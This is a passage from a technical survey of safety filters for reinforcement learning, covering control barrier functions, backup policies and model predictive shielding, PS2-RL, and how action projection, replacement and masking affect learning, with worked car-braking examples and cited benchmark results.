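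The filtered agents also learned faster. On the pendulum task, both quickly came close to the best possible result. In traffic, filtered TRPO learned faster than plain TRPO and reached a better policy. DDPG never learned to drive well, but its filtered version stayed safe anyway. Part of the gain comes from a second network that learns the filter's past corrections and adds them to the policy's next proposal. The agent therefore continues learning from the actions that it actually carried out. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene. (Projection can also disturb the learning signal, as a later section explains.)

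The guarantee is probabilistic, because the true dynamics may lie outside the estimated margin of error. It also assumes a valid *h*. If no action meets the condition, the program allows the smallest possible shortfall ε, and the system may enter forbidden states. If ε never exceeds some maximum ε_max, the system stays within a slightly larger set, *h* ≥ −ε_max/λ, with the same high probability.

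More recent work has put barrier-trained policies on much more complex robots. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with a barrier filter and a penalty for actions that the filter had to correct, then ran the policy on the real robot without the filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs up to 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled.

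These demonstrations are impressive, but without the filter there is no guarantee. Yang and colleagues measured the filter's effect in a simpler simulation, in which an agent had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random environments. The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 99.0% of them with the filter and 92.7% without it. An agent trained with the filter alone dropped from 98.8% to 38.7% when the filter was removed, presumably because it had come to rely on the corrections. Training with only the penalty gave 91.9%, so the penalty could account for most of the safety that remained without the filter.

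### Actions that take effect late

The choice *h* = 12*d* − *v*² works well because it includes the speed, which the accelerator changes directly. With the more obvious choice *h* = *d*, ḣ is −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter cannot change ḣ by adjusting the acceleration. The acceleration affects the distance only after two integrations, first into speed and then into distance.

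A higher-order barrier function solves this by adding a second condition. Define

ψ = ḣ + α₁*h*

and require ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. This keeps ψ from becoming negative, and as long as ψ is not negative, ḣ ≥ −α₁*h*, so *h* stays non-negative too. Both must be non-negative at the start. For the car, ψ is α₁*d* − *v*, and the condition on the acceleration is

*a* ≤ α₁α₂*d* − (α₁ + α₂)*v*

Rotor torque takes more steps to affect a drone's position. It changes the drone's rate of rotation, which changes its tilt, then its velocity and finally its position. Earlier drone filters usually corrected the commanded acceleration and left a separate controller to produce it, but an abrupt command may require a tilt that this controller cannot achieve. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) instead differentiated the distance condition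 four times and applied the filter directly to thrust and torque.

A real quadrotor flew three times through a netted area with nine cylindrical obstacles. The reference path ran through some of them, and the filter steered the drone around them without a collision. The onboard computer solved each quadratic program within the 4 milliseconds available at 250 updates per second. In 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided and reached its goal 261 times. In the other 39 flights it got stuck at the edge of an obstacle, because the closest safe action to the one proposed was to remain in place. Barrier filters often cause such deadlocks because they correct one action at a time and do not plan a way around obstacles.

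This is the strongest hardware result with a barrier filter running in flight, but the drone followed a conventional planning controller rather than a learned policy, though the filter would accept commands from either. Liu and colleagues used the continuous-time condition and judged from their experiments that sampling had a negligible effect. The flights therefore support the method but don't give a hard guarantee for the real drone.

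### When no action passes

The higher-order condition does not account for how hard the car can brake. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, it becomes *a* ≤ 4*d* − 4*v*, which lets a car at 18 m/s keep its speed until it is 18 metres from the wall, even though it needs 27 metres to stop. The condition soon requires more braking than the car can produce, and the quadratic program then has no solution.

Rahmadiansah tested how this depends on the available acceleration. A simulated drone followed a path that ran through the safety zones around three obstacles. With an acceleration limit of 0.5 m/s², the program had no solution at 352 of the recorded time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into a forbidden zone. At 0.75 m/s², the program always had a solution and the drone stayed outside the forbidden zones. The program can also lack a solution when the drone could avoid any one of several obstacles but not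 all of them at once. The paper's safety theorem assumes that a solution exists at every moment.

With an acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s², which was enough to avoid the obstacles, the drone's typical distance from its planned path rose from 4 to 75 centimetres, and the applied command differed from the proposed one 41% of the time. Much of this was unavoidable because the planned path was unsafe. The drone also passed within about a millimetre of the forbidden zone, which leaves almost no room for measurement error. The zone already included a 45-centimetre buffer around each obstacle, but an engineer who wants a guarantee has to show that such a buffer covers the worst error.

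### Finding a valid barrier function

The engineer needs an *h* whose safe set is control-invariant under the real limits of the motors and brakes, so that the program always has a solution. Backward elimination and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability address this same problem, and barrier functions do not make it easier. For the car, the braking-distance formula gave a suitable *h*. Cheng and colleagues describe the general computation as difficult and leave it to future work.

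If polynomials describe the system, a program can search for a polynomial *h* that makes certain expressions sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so this proves that the barrier condition holds. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the program fixes one group, solves for the rest and then swaps them. Ames and colleagues report that researchers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way.

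Both tasks involve few variables. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, write that constructing and verifying barrier functions scales poorly with the number of variables and often makes the agent too cautious. In larger systems, a verified neural network can replace the formula. Yun and colleagues compute *h* from a backup policy during operation instead of specifying it in advance. Their method achieved 100% safety in simulation on a quadrotor task with ten variables.

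## Backup plans: acting only while a safe way out remains

The hardest part of building a barrier filter is finding a valid safe set in advance. Engineers can often avoid this because they already know a manoeuvre that ends in a safe condition, such as braking a car to a standstill or slowing a drone to a hover. A backup policy is a simple controller that carries out such a manoeuvre. Before each action, the filter uses the model to predict the next state, then simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated manoeuvre reaches the safe condition without a violation, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

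For the car, the backup policy is full braking at 6 m/s². Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at 18 m/s and the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second. The car would then be 20.75 metres away at 19 m/s and would need 30.1 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. Full braking would stop the car 3 metres from the wall, and the agent can propose another action half a second later. The filter only has to check the state the car would reach next, so it doesn't need a map of all the safe states.

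### The Simplex architecture

This idea came from outside reinforcement learning. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha that describes the Simplex architecture. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can verify, and a simple controller that engineers trust. Switching logic gives control to the simple controller before the system leaves the states from which it can recover.

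In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and then quickly checks whether the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

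Commands to a machine are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha points out that the system only needs to check that the simple controller could still cope with the resulting state. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller developed for it and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Trust in the secondary controller came from more than 25 years of use, which is good evidence but not proof.

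The switching logic and the simple controller also have to keep working when the complex software fails. Engineers therefore have to prevent a neural network from overwriting the memory these components use, or from using so much computing time that the brakes respond late.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned the principle into an algorithm for learned policies, assuming known dynamics without disturbances. At each step, the shield does the following:

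1. Predict the next state under the learned policy's action.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state for up to *N* steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without a violation, carry out the learned action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

A state is recoverable if the simulation in step 2 succeeds from it. By induction, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. If the shield accepts the learned action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has checked it. If the shield rejects the action, the system follows the manoeuvre that made the current state recoverable, and the rest of that manoeuvre is still available at the next step.

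Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the machine to a state of rest, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. A running robot, for example, would slow down and then stand upright. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield relies only on the simulated outcome. A poor recovery policy makes the shield reject more actions but does not make the shield unsafe.

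Staying at rest can be difficult too. A pole balanced on a cart falls over at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a linear controller near the balance point and verifies in advance the region where it works. This region is the only set that has to be computed beforehand. The verification is strictly valid only for polynomial dynamics. For other systems, Bastani uses polynomial approximations and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

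Like set-based reachability, Bastani's shield suits unfamiliar surroundings because it only checks the current situation. It simulates the backup policy among the obstacles that the robot's sensors detect, so it doesn't need a safe set computed beforehand with the obstacles' positions as extra variables. Computing time grows in proportion to *N*, and if the check runs out of time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable and use the backup.

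However, this shield can only choose between the learned action and the backup action, so in the example it brakes at 6 m/s², although about 3.89 m/s² would have been enough. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a shield that, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), searches for the way back to safety that earns the most reward. For systems with random disturbances, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses sampling to estimate whether recovery will succeed, so its guarantee is probabilistic.

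### The safe set that a backup policy defines

A backup policy defines a safe set even if nobody writes the set down. Let the base set be a small set in which a known controller can keep the system forever, such as standstill in front of the wall. For a backup policy π_b and a time limit *T*, the implicit safe set is

C_T(π_b) = {states from which π_b reaches the base set within *T* seconds without a violation}

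This set is control-invariant because, after one second of the manoeuvre, the system can reach the base set within *T* − 1 more seconds and stay there.

For the car, the set contains all states with *v*² ≤ 12*d* and *v* ≤ 6*T*. With a limit of two seconds, the filter would never let the car exceed 12 m/s, however far away the wall was, while three seconds would be just enough for 18 m/s. If the backup policy braked at only 3 m/s², the car would need to be 54 metres from the wall at 18 m/s, rather than 27. The filter remains safe with a worse backup policy, but a better one or a longer time limit makes it less conservative.

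The implicit set also supplies a barrier function, whose value is the smallest safety margin along the simulated manoeuvre. A filter called a backup control barrier function applies the barrier condition to points along the manoeuvre and chooses the action closest to the proposed one that meets it. Unlike Bastani's shield, it can brake partially. In the exact version, a permitted action exists at every state in the implicit set, because the backup policy's action satisfies all the constraints. Ordinary barrier filters can fail because no action is permitted, as the previous section described.

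### Yesterday's plan is still valid today

A filter can also search for an escape plan instead of relying on a fixed backup policy. This is the approach of the predictive safety filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed for use with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Leaving out uncertainty, the filter chooses a sequence of actions *u*₀ to *u*_{N−1} that solves

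minimise |*u*₀ − *u*_policy|² subject to *x*_{k+1} = *f*(*x*_k, *u*_k), every *x*_k permitted, and *x*_N in the base set

The first action, *u*₀, should be as close as possible to the agent's proposal, and the later actions are there only to prove that a way out remains. The filter carries out *u*₀ and then solves the problem again from the new state.

At 30 metres and 18 m/s, with seven steps of half a second, the filter would brake at 3.89 m/s² for one step and plan full braking for the other six. Half a second later, those six steps are still valid, and the car can add a seventh in which it stands still, because standstill is in the base set. So if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. The filter may find a better plan at each step, but it doesn't have to. If the solver fails or takes too long, the car can follow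 the old plan to a stop.

The backup plan must end in the base set. Otherwise, a filter that checked only one second ahead would let the car coast past the point where it could still stop.

Recursive feasibility also depends on accurate predictions. In the example, the car has less than a centimetre to spare after the first step, so a small gust could make every remaining plan end in the wall. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. One precaution is to tighten the constraints along the plan to leave a margin for later errors. They also add a second optimization problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. The system may violate its constraints on the way back.

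Engineers can also combine backup plans with set-based reachability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a robot that starts with a safe plan, such as staying where it is. In each cycle the agent proposes a new plan, and the program checks whether any state the robot could reach under it would cause a collision. If so, the program tries to adjust the plan, and if that fails, the robot carries out a failsafe manoeuvre. Selim, Alanwar and El-Kharashi (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control*, instead use a predictive controller to find the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, and they penalize the agent for proposing an unsafe one. Their filter outperformed other safe learning methods in simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor. Both methods build their reachable sets from data, so their guarantees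 also depend on how well the data represent the system.

### Choosing when to switch

A backup policy can make a filter interfere with a policy that would have been safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car on a five-lane road. The car's own lane was clear, but its backup manoeuvre was a move to an empty lane farther over, and another vehicle was moving in the lane between. Model predictive shielding and the backup barrier filter sometimes forced a lane change while that was still possible, although the car could have continued straight ahead.

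A method called gatekeeper avoids much of this interference. Model predictive shielding checks what would happen if the system followed its policy for one step and then switched to the backup. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the policy if any of them works, so it accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more. On the road, the policy kept control the whole time with gatekeeper, which looked up to six seconds ahead, but only 67.5% of the time with model predictive shielding and 60.8% with the barrier filter.

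The difference was larger in a narrow hallway, where a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter on the way was a side pocket. With the other two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal, while with gatekeeper it waited there for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the goal. Checking the switching times in parallel took an average of 1.3 milliseconds per decision. The experiments ran five trials per scenario and used conventional controllers rather than learned policies.

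Gatekeeper gives the robot more freedom than model predictive shielding, which checks that the robot can escape after the very next step. But if Gatekeeper's backup will only work after four more seconds, the robot has no verified escape until then, and its safety depends on the policy and the obstacles behaving as predicted.

### PS2-RL: learning a better backup

A hand-designed backup policy may recover from only a small fraction of the safe states. PS2-RL, the method by Yun and colleagues from the previous section, first trains the backup policy to make the implicit safe set as large as possible, then trains the task policy inside that set.

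The method starts with a certified base set, a region around an equilibrium within which a linear controller provably keeps the system. For a quadrotor, this is a region around a steady hover. Outside the base set, a neural network steers the system towards it. The network is trained with a reward of β^*N*, with β between 0 and 1, if the system reaches the base set after *N* steps without entering a forbidden state, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.92, the reward is 0.66 for arriving after 5 steps and 0.19 after 20, so the network learns to reach the base set quickly. This training takes place in simulation and includes safety violations. The guarantee applies from the next phase on, when the backup policy no longer changes.

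At each decision, the program simulates the learned backup policy from the current state, so nobody has to prove that the policy works everywhere. The program also calculates how a small change in that state would shift each point of the manoeuvre, which gives a list of linear constraints on the action. A projection layer at the end of the task network then outputs the closest action that satisfies them. The layer is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's weights affects the corrected action. As *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, such differentiable corrections are available only for continuous actions, so a valve that is either open or closed would need another method.

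Fixing the backup policy before training the task policy matters for safety. *RECREG* (2026) trains both at the same time, and its shield relies on the current estimate of which states are safe. Early in learning, that estimate can be wrong, and the shield can then let unsafe actions through.

### Results on two tracking tasks

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which the reference path deliberately leaves the safe set. In the first, the path for a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle with a position, speed and heading, swung 2.5 metres to either side of a lane, crossing the boundaries at 1.8 metres. In the second, the path for a quadrotor with ten state variables was a vertical loop with a full flip that rose to 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. They trained ten policies per method and tested each on 1,000 episodes.

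The comparison methods include Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of the learning algorithm SAC, both with a cost limit of zero. Two other SAC agents were penalized for each step in a forbidden state, one by 1 point and the other by 1,000. CBF-RL used a barrier filter in both training and testing. The errors are root-mean-square distances from the reference path, averaged over the middle half of the ten policies.

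| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: lateral error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
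| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Lagrangian SAC | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

On the unicycle, PS2-RL followed the curve as closely as the low-penalty agent, which left the safe set in almost every episode. Even a vehicle that followed the curve perfectly wherever the lane boundary allowed would have an error of about 0.35 metres. PS2-RL tracked speed less accurately than the hand-designed backup (an error of 0.80 m/s compared with 0.43 m/s) because the reward put much more weight on lateral position.

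The high-penalty agent is the most serious competitor. It needed no backup policy or projection layer, and it violated the ceiling in only about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres. But its errors were about twice those of PS2-RL, and its perfect record on the unicycle is weaker evidence than a proof. CPO's results are less informative about the merits of expected-cost methods, because an error of more than 10 metres on a loop 3 metres wide means that it had not learned the manoeuvre at all.

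Model predictive shielding's violations on the unicycle are surprising because Bastani's theorem rules them out. Yun and colleagues attribute them to rapid switching between the two policies near the lane boundary. But the theorem allows rapid switching as long as the starting state is recoverable and the shield's simulation is exact, so the test must not have met one of these assumptions. Yun and colleagues chose the starting states using their own backup policy and used them for every method, so the shield's recovery policy may have been unable to recover from some of them.

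The learned backup policy could recover from many more states than the hand-designed one. On the unicycle, the share of recoverable states in the test region rose from 23% to 33%. On the quadrotor, the share of relevant states it could recover from rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling from 35.5% to 69.3%. In a separate test with a time limit of three seconds instead of one, the unicycle's implicit set covered 98.2% of the states that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability classified as safe at 5 m/s, so the method can come close to the largest safe set in a system small enough to check.

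The projection layer has to stay in place after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from their best quadrotor policy, the drone flew above the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 49 centimetres. They also added the layer to an ordinary tracking policy that had been trained without it. With the layer added, this policy was safe in every episode, but the policy trained with the layer had 41% to 45% smaller errors in position, speed and attitude.

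On a single Nvidia V100 graphics card, the backup policy took 14 minutes to train for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, while the task policy took 4.35 and 12.75 hours. A decision took 0.34 milliseconds on the unicycle and 0.62 milliseconds on the quadrotor, well within the 50 and 20 milliseconds available. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on each side of the quadrotor, the number of constraints in each decision rose from 110 to 312, but a decision still took 0.82 milliseconds. All 10,000 test episodes remained safe. The computation needed to simulate the backup policy and its sensitivities grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially.

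### What PS2-RL assumes

The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model in which the action enters the equations linearly. It does not cover wind, worn motors or sensor errors. If only a differentiable simulator is available, the constraints become approximations, and Yun and colleagues suggest adding safety margins to compensate. The system must also start in a state from which the backup policy succeeds. The researchers ensured this by rejecting all other starting states, but an operator would have to run the same check before switching on a real machine.

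The program also checks the backup manoeuvre only every 0.05 seconds for the unicycle and every 0.02 seconds for the quadrotor. At its starting speed of 4.5 m/s, the quadrotor moves 9 centimetres between checks. The proof covers the motion between checks only if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller runs fast enough, and the reported safety rates refer to the sampled times. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot, and they leave uncertain dynamics and safety constraints based on camera images to future work.

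## How blocking actions changes what the agent learns

An agent learns from what happens after it acts, so a filter that changes its actions also changes what it learns. Two filters with the same guarantee can lead to very different policies, depending on what each filter does with an unsafe proposed action and what the learning algorithm records afterwards.

### Replacement, projection and masking

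Krasowski and colleagues sort the provable methods by how they change an action. In this example, the car is again 30 metres from the wall and moving at 18 m/s, where the safe accelerations for the next half second run from −6 to about −3.89 m/s². This time its engine is slightly stronger, so the full range is −6 to 3 m/s², and the policy proposes 2 m/s².

Action replacement swaps the agent's proposed action for a safe one. The substitute can be the backup policy's action, here full braking at −6, or a random draw from the safe action set, which averages about −4.9. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, here −3.89.

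Action masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses. If the agent chooses from a finite list, the program sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the others. A policy that gave 10% to −6, 20% to −4 and 70% to unsafe accelerations would then choose −6 a third of the time and −4 two thirds of the time. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the full range into the safe one:

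a_new = (a − a_min) × (s_max − s_min) / (a_max − a_min) + s_min

Here a_min and a_max are the limits of the full range, and s_min and s_max are those of the safe range. The proposal of 2 becomes 8 × 2.11 / 9 − 6, or about −4.12. Rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe, such as −5, which becomes about −5.77. The same network output can produce different actions in different states.

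The choice also affects how much freedom the agent has at the next step.

| Method | Acceleration applied | Safe accelerations half a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −6 | −6 to −3.45 |
| Rescaling | −4.12 | −6 to −5.71 |
| Projection | −3.89 | −6 only |

Projection takes the car exactly to the edge of the safe set, where full braking is the only safe action left. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few safe actions, and small numerical errors could then leave the optimization problem without a solution.

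The methods also differ in the information they need. Replacement needs only one verified action, so it still works when there is no time to verify others. Masking needs a large part of the safe action set, because an agent that can choose from only one or two actions has little to learn from. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are a finite list.

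### Effects on exploration

An untrained policy might propose every acceleration between −6 and 3 equally often. About 77% of its proposals would then be unsafe in this state. Projection changes every unsafe proposal to −3.89, and replacement by full braking changes it to −6, so the agent gets a lot of experience with one action and little with the rest. Random replacement and rescaling spread the trials evenly over the safe range.

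Even after the policy has developed preferences, random replacement keeps adding arbitrary safe actions. This helps the agent explore but makes it harder to use what it has learned. Rescaling preserves the shape of the policy's distribution, so the agent explores as it would without a mask, but within a narrower range.

### Which action to record

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the policy proposed 2 m/s² but the car braked at 6 m/s², the designer has to choose which action the algorithm stores. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. In the table, the agent loses half a point for the half second that has passed, and the optional penalty for an intervention is 1 point.

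| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | −0.5 |
| Adaption penalty | 2 | −1.5 |
| Safe action | −6 | −0.5 |
| Both | 2, and separately −6 | −1.5, and separately −0.5 |

Recording −6 correctly describes what the car did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, a network that predicts future reward, learn from the executed action. This suits off-policy algorithms such as SAC, TD3 and DQN, which can learn from actions that another controller chose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, which might almost never choose −6 itself. The naive record is also correct if the filter is considered part of the car, since requesting 2 m/s² in this state does lead to full braking.

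### A benchmark with two machines

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Both tasks included bounded random disturbances. They trained agents with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and repeated each run from ten random starts. All the filters used the same control-invariant set. For replacement, they drew a random safe action, and for masking, they used the rescaling formula.

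No agent with a provable method committed a safety violation, while the unfiltered agents committed them during training, even after their performance had stopped improving. The filtered agents also performed better at the start and converged about as fast or faster.

On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, where the safe action set fits less well into a box. Among the recording options, the adaption penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Agents trained this way also outperformed the average unfiltered agent. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement moves the action farther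 from anything the policy would have chosen.

They therefore recommend replacement with a penalty, and projection only for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. This is reasonable advice for similar tasks, but two stabilization tasks are a narrow basis for a ranking. In both, the safest state is also the goal, so a penalty for approaching the boundary also pushes the agent towards the goal. This doesn't hold for a robot that has to pass close to obstacles.

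### Action aliasing

A more specific problem with projection is that it can turn different proposals into the same action. In the car example, proposals of 2, 0 and −3 all become −3.89, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and analyse how it affects learning. The effect depends on where the engineer places the filter.

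If the filter belongs to the environment, the learning algorithm does not know about it and treats its corrections as part of how the car behaves. Consider a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action *u* in each state. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ in proportion to

(∂u/∂θ) × (∂q/∂u)

where *q* is the critic's prediction of future reward. Above −3.89, changing *u* has no effect on what the car does, so an accurate critic is flat there and the second factor is zero. A policy that proposes 2 gets no indication that −5 would be better.

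If the filter belongs to the policy, it forms the network's last layer, as in PS2-RL. The critic then rates only the executed action *a*, and the chain rule adds a factor:

(∂u/∂θ) × (∂a/∂u) × (∂q/∂a)

The critic's slope is now informative, but *a* stays at −3.89 when *u* changes slightly, so the middle factor is zero and the update is zero again.

With several action variables, the agent loses only part of the information. In the earlier example of a robot that may approach a post at up to 2 m/s, proposals of 3, 4 and 5 m/s forwards all become 2, so the robot learns nothing about its forward speed, but it can still learn whether to move left or right. In a corner between two constraints, it can lose the information about both forward and sideways movement.

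Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected reward is the same for both placements if the safe action sets are convex, which makes the closest safe action unique. With algorithms such as A2C, whose policy outputs probabilities and whose critic rates states rather than actions, both placements also produce identical updates at every iteration.

With deterministic policies, the two placements of the filter give different results because of the critic's errors. When the filter is in the environment, the update is zero only if the critic is accurate, and a trained critic's errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow. When the filter is in the policy, the program computes an update of exactly zero, however well the critic is trained.

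### Remedies for aliasing

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = *w* × |*u* − *a*|²

For the car, the penalty is 34.7*w* for proposing 2 but only 0.8*w* for proposing −3, so the agent can learn which proposal is closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often did better than constant ones. They report that experiments with a real quadrotor in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) confirmed this.

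If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not help, because it cannot change the zero that the filter introduces into the chain rule. Researchers instead add the squared distance directly to the policy's loss, which pulls proposals to the boundary of the safe action set but no farther. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties for the original proposal. Training the policy with this critic can also move its proposals into the interior of the set.

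They tested these options on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot navigating around three obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives mean returns for TD3, which uses deterministic policies. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result for the best of four weights *w*.

| Task | In environment | In environment, with penalty | In policy | In policy, with distance term | In policy, with penalty critic |
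|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy did clearly worse than placing it in the environment on the three harder tasks, where several runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it usually did as well or better, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Many of the smaller differences mean little, since returns varied widely between runs and the best penalty weight was chosen after seeing the results. Markgraf and colleagues consider a filter in the environment a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

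The penalty can greatly reduce how often the filter intervenes. On the quadrotor, the filter in the environment intervened 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the largest one. But a large penalty weight can also lower the return. On the pendulum, the largest weight lowered the mean return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, A2C's return fell from −19.5 to −56.1, and its filter intervened more often.

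### Masks for continuous actions

Masking avoids aliasing if it maps different proposals to different safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues' rescaling formula does this, but it requires the set of safe actions to be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the safe actions form a narrow diagonal strip, the largest such box inside it may leave out most of them. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extended continuous masking to more general shapes and applied it to four benchmark environments.

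One such method, the ray mask, draws a line from the centre of the safe action set through the proposed action. It then shortens the distance from the centre in proportion:

new distance = old distance × (distance to the safe boundary) / (distance to the limit of the full range)

In the car example, the centre of the safe range is −4.94. The safe boundary above it is 1.06 away, and the limit of the full range is 7.94 away. A proposal of 2 is 6.94 from the centre. The mask reduces that distance to 0.92, which gives an acceleration of −4.02. A proposal of 0 becomes −4.28, so the learner can still distinguish the two proposals. Below the centre, the safe range and the full range both end at −6, so the mask changes nothing there.

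*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* generalizes the ray mask for algorithms that calculate gradients through the filter. The safe action set must be star-shaped, meaning the straight line from the centre to any safe action stays inside the set.

*X-Safe* (2026) adapts the method to robot arms. Its rays start from the arm's current position instead of the centre of the set, so the mask stops the arm only if the policy's original action was to stop. The mask also leaves an action unchanged if the safe set covers the whole range in that direction. Unlike projection, it does not concentrate actions on the safety boundary.

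These masks avoid the zero gradient, but they weaken the learning signal where the safe range is narrow. With rescaling, a change of 1 m/s² in the proposed acceleration changes the applied acceleration by only 0.23 m/s².

### When safety costs nothing

Oh and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under ideal conditions, a filter does not reduce the performance that an agent can eventually reach. They define a perfect filter φ by two conditions, which apply in every state *s* of the largest control-invariant set without forbidden states:

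- φ(*s*, *a*) is a safe action, whatever action *a* the agent proposes.
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* if *a* is already safe.

With such a filter, every run that starts in the set stays safe during training. A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision problems also converges on the filtered one. If it finds a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, that policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never commits a violation.

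The proof of the last part rests on one observation. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Then

max over all *a* of Q(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) = max over safe *a* of Q(*s*, *a*)

The two sides are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. In the car example, the agent may propose any acceleration from −6 to 3, but it can obtain any acceleration from −6 to −3.89 and no others. This holds in every state, so the filtered problem and the safety-constrained problem have the same best values. The equation holds however the filter handles unsafe proposals, so it covers both full braking and projection. Rescaling does not meet the second condition, but its outputs also cover the whole safe range, so the equation still holds.

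The result is correct and useful, but it shows only that the agent loses no reward compared with the best safe policy. If a policy that occasionally crashes would earn more, the agent gives up the difference. The theorem also covers what the agent eventually reaches, not how long it takes. To prove convergence, Oh and colleagues assume that the algorithm's usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold with the filter in place. Neural networks trained by gradient steps often have no convergence proof that could carry over to the filtered environment. With action aliasing, for example, the best policy exists in the filtered environment, but TD3 may stop before finding it.

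### Safety-Gymnasium with two filters

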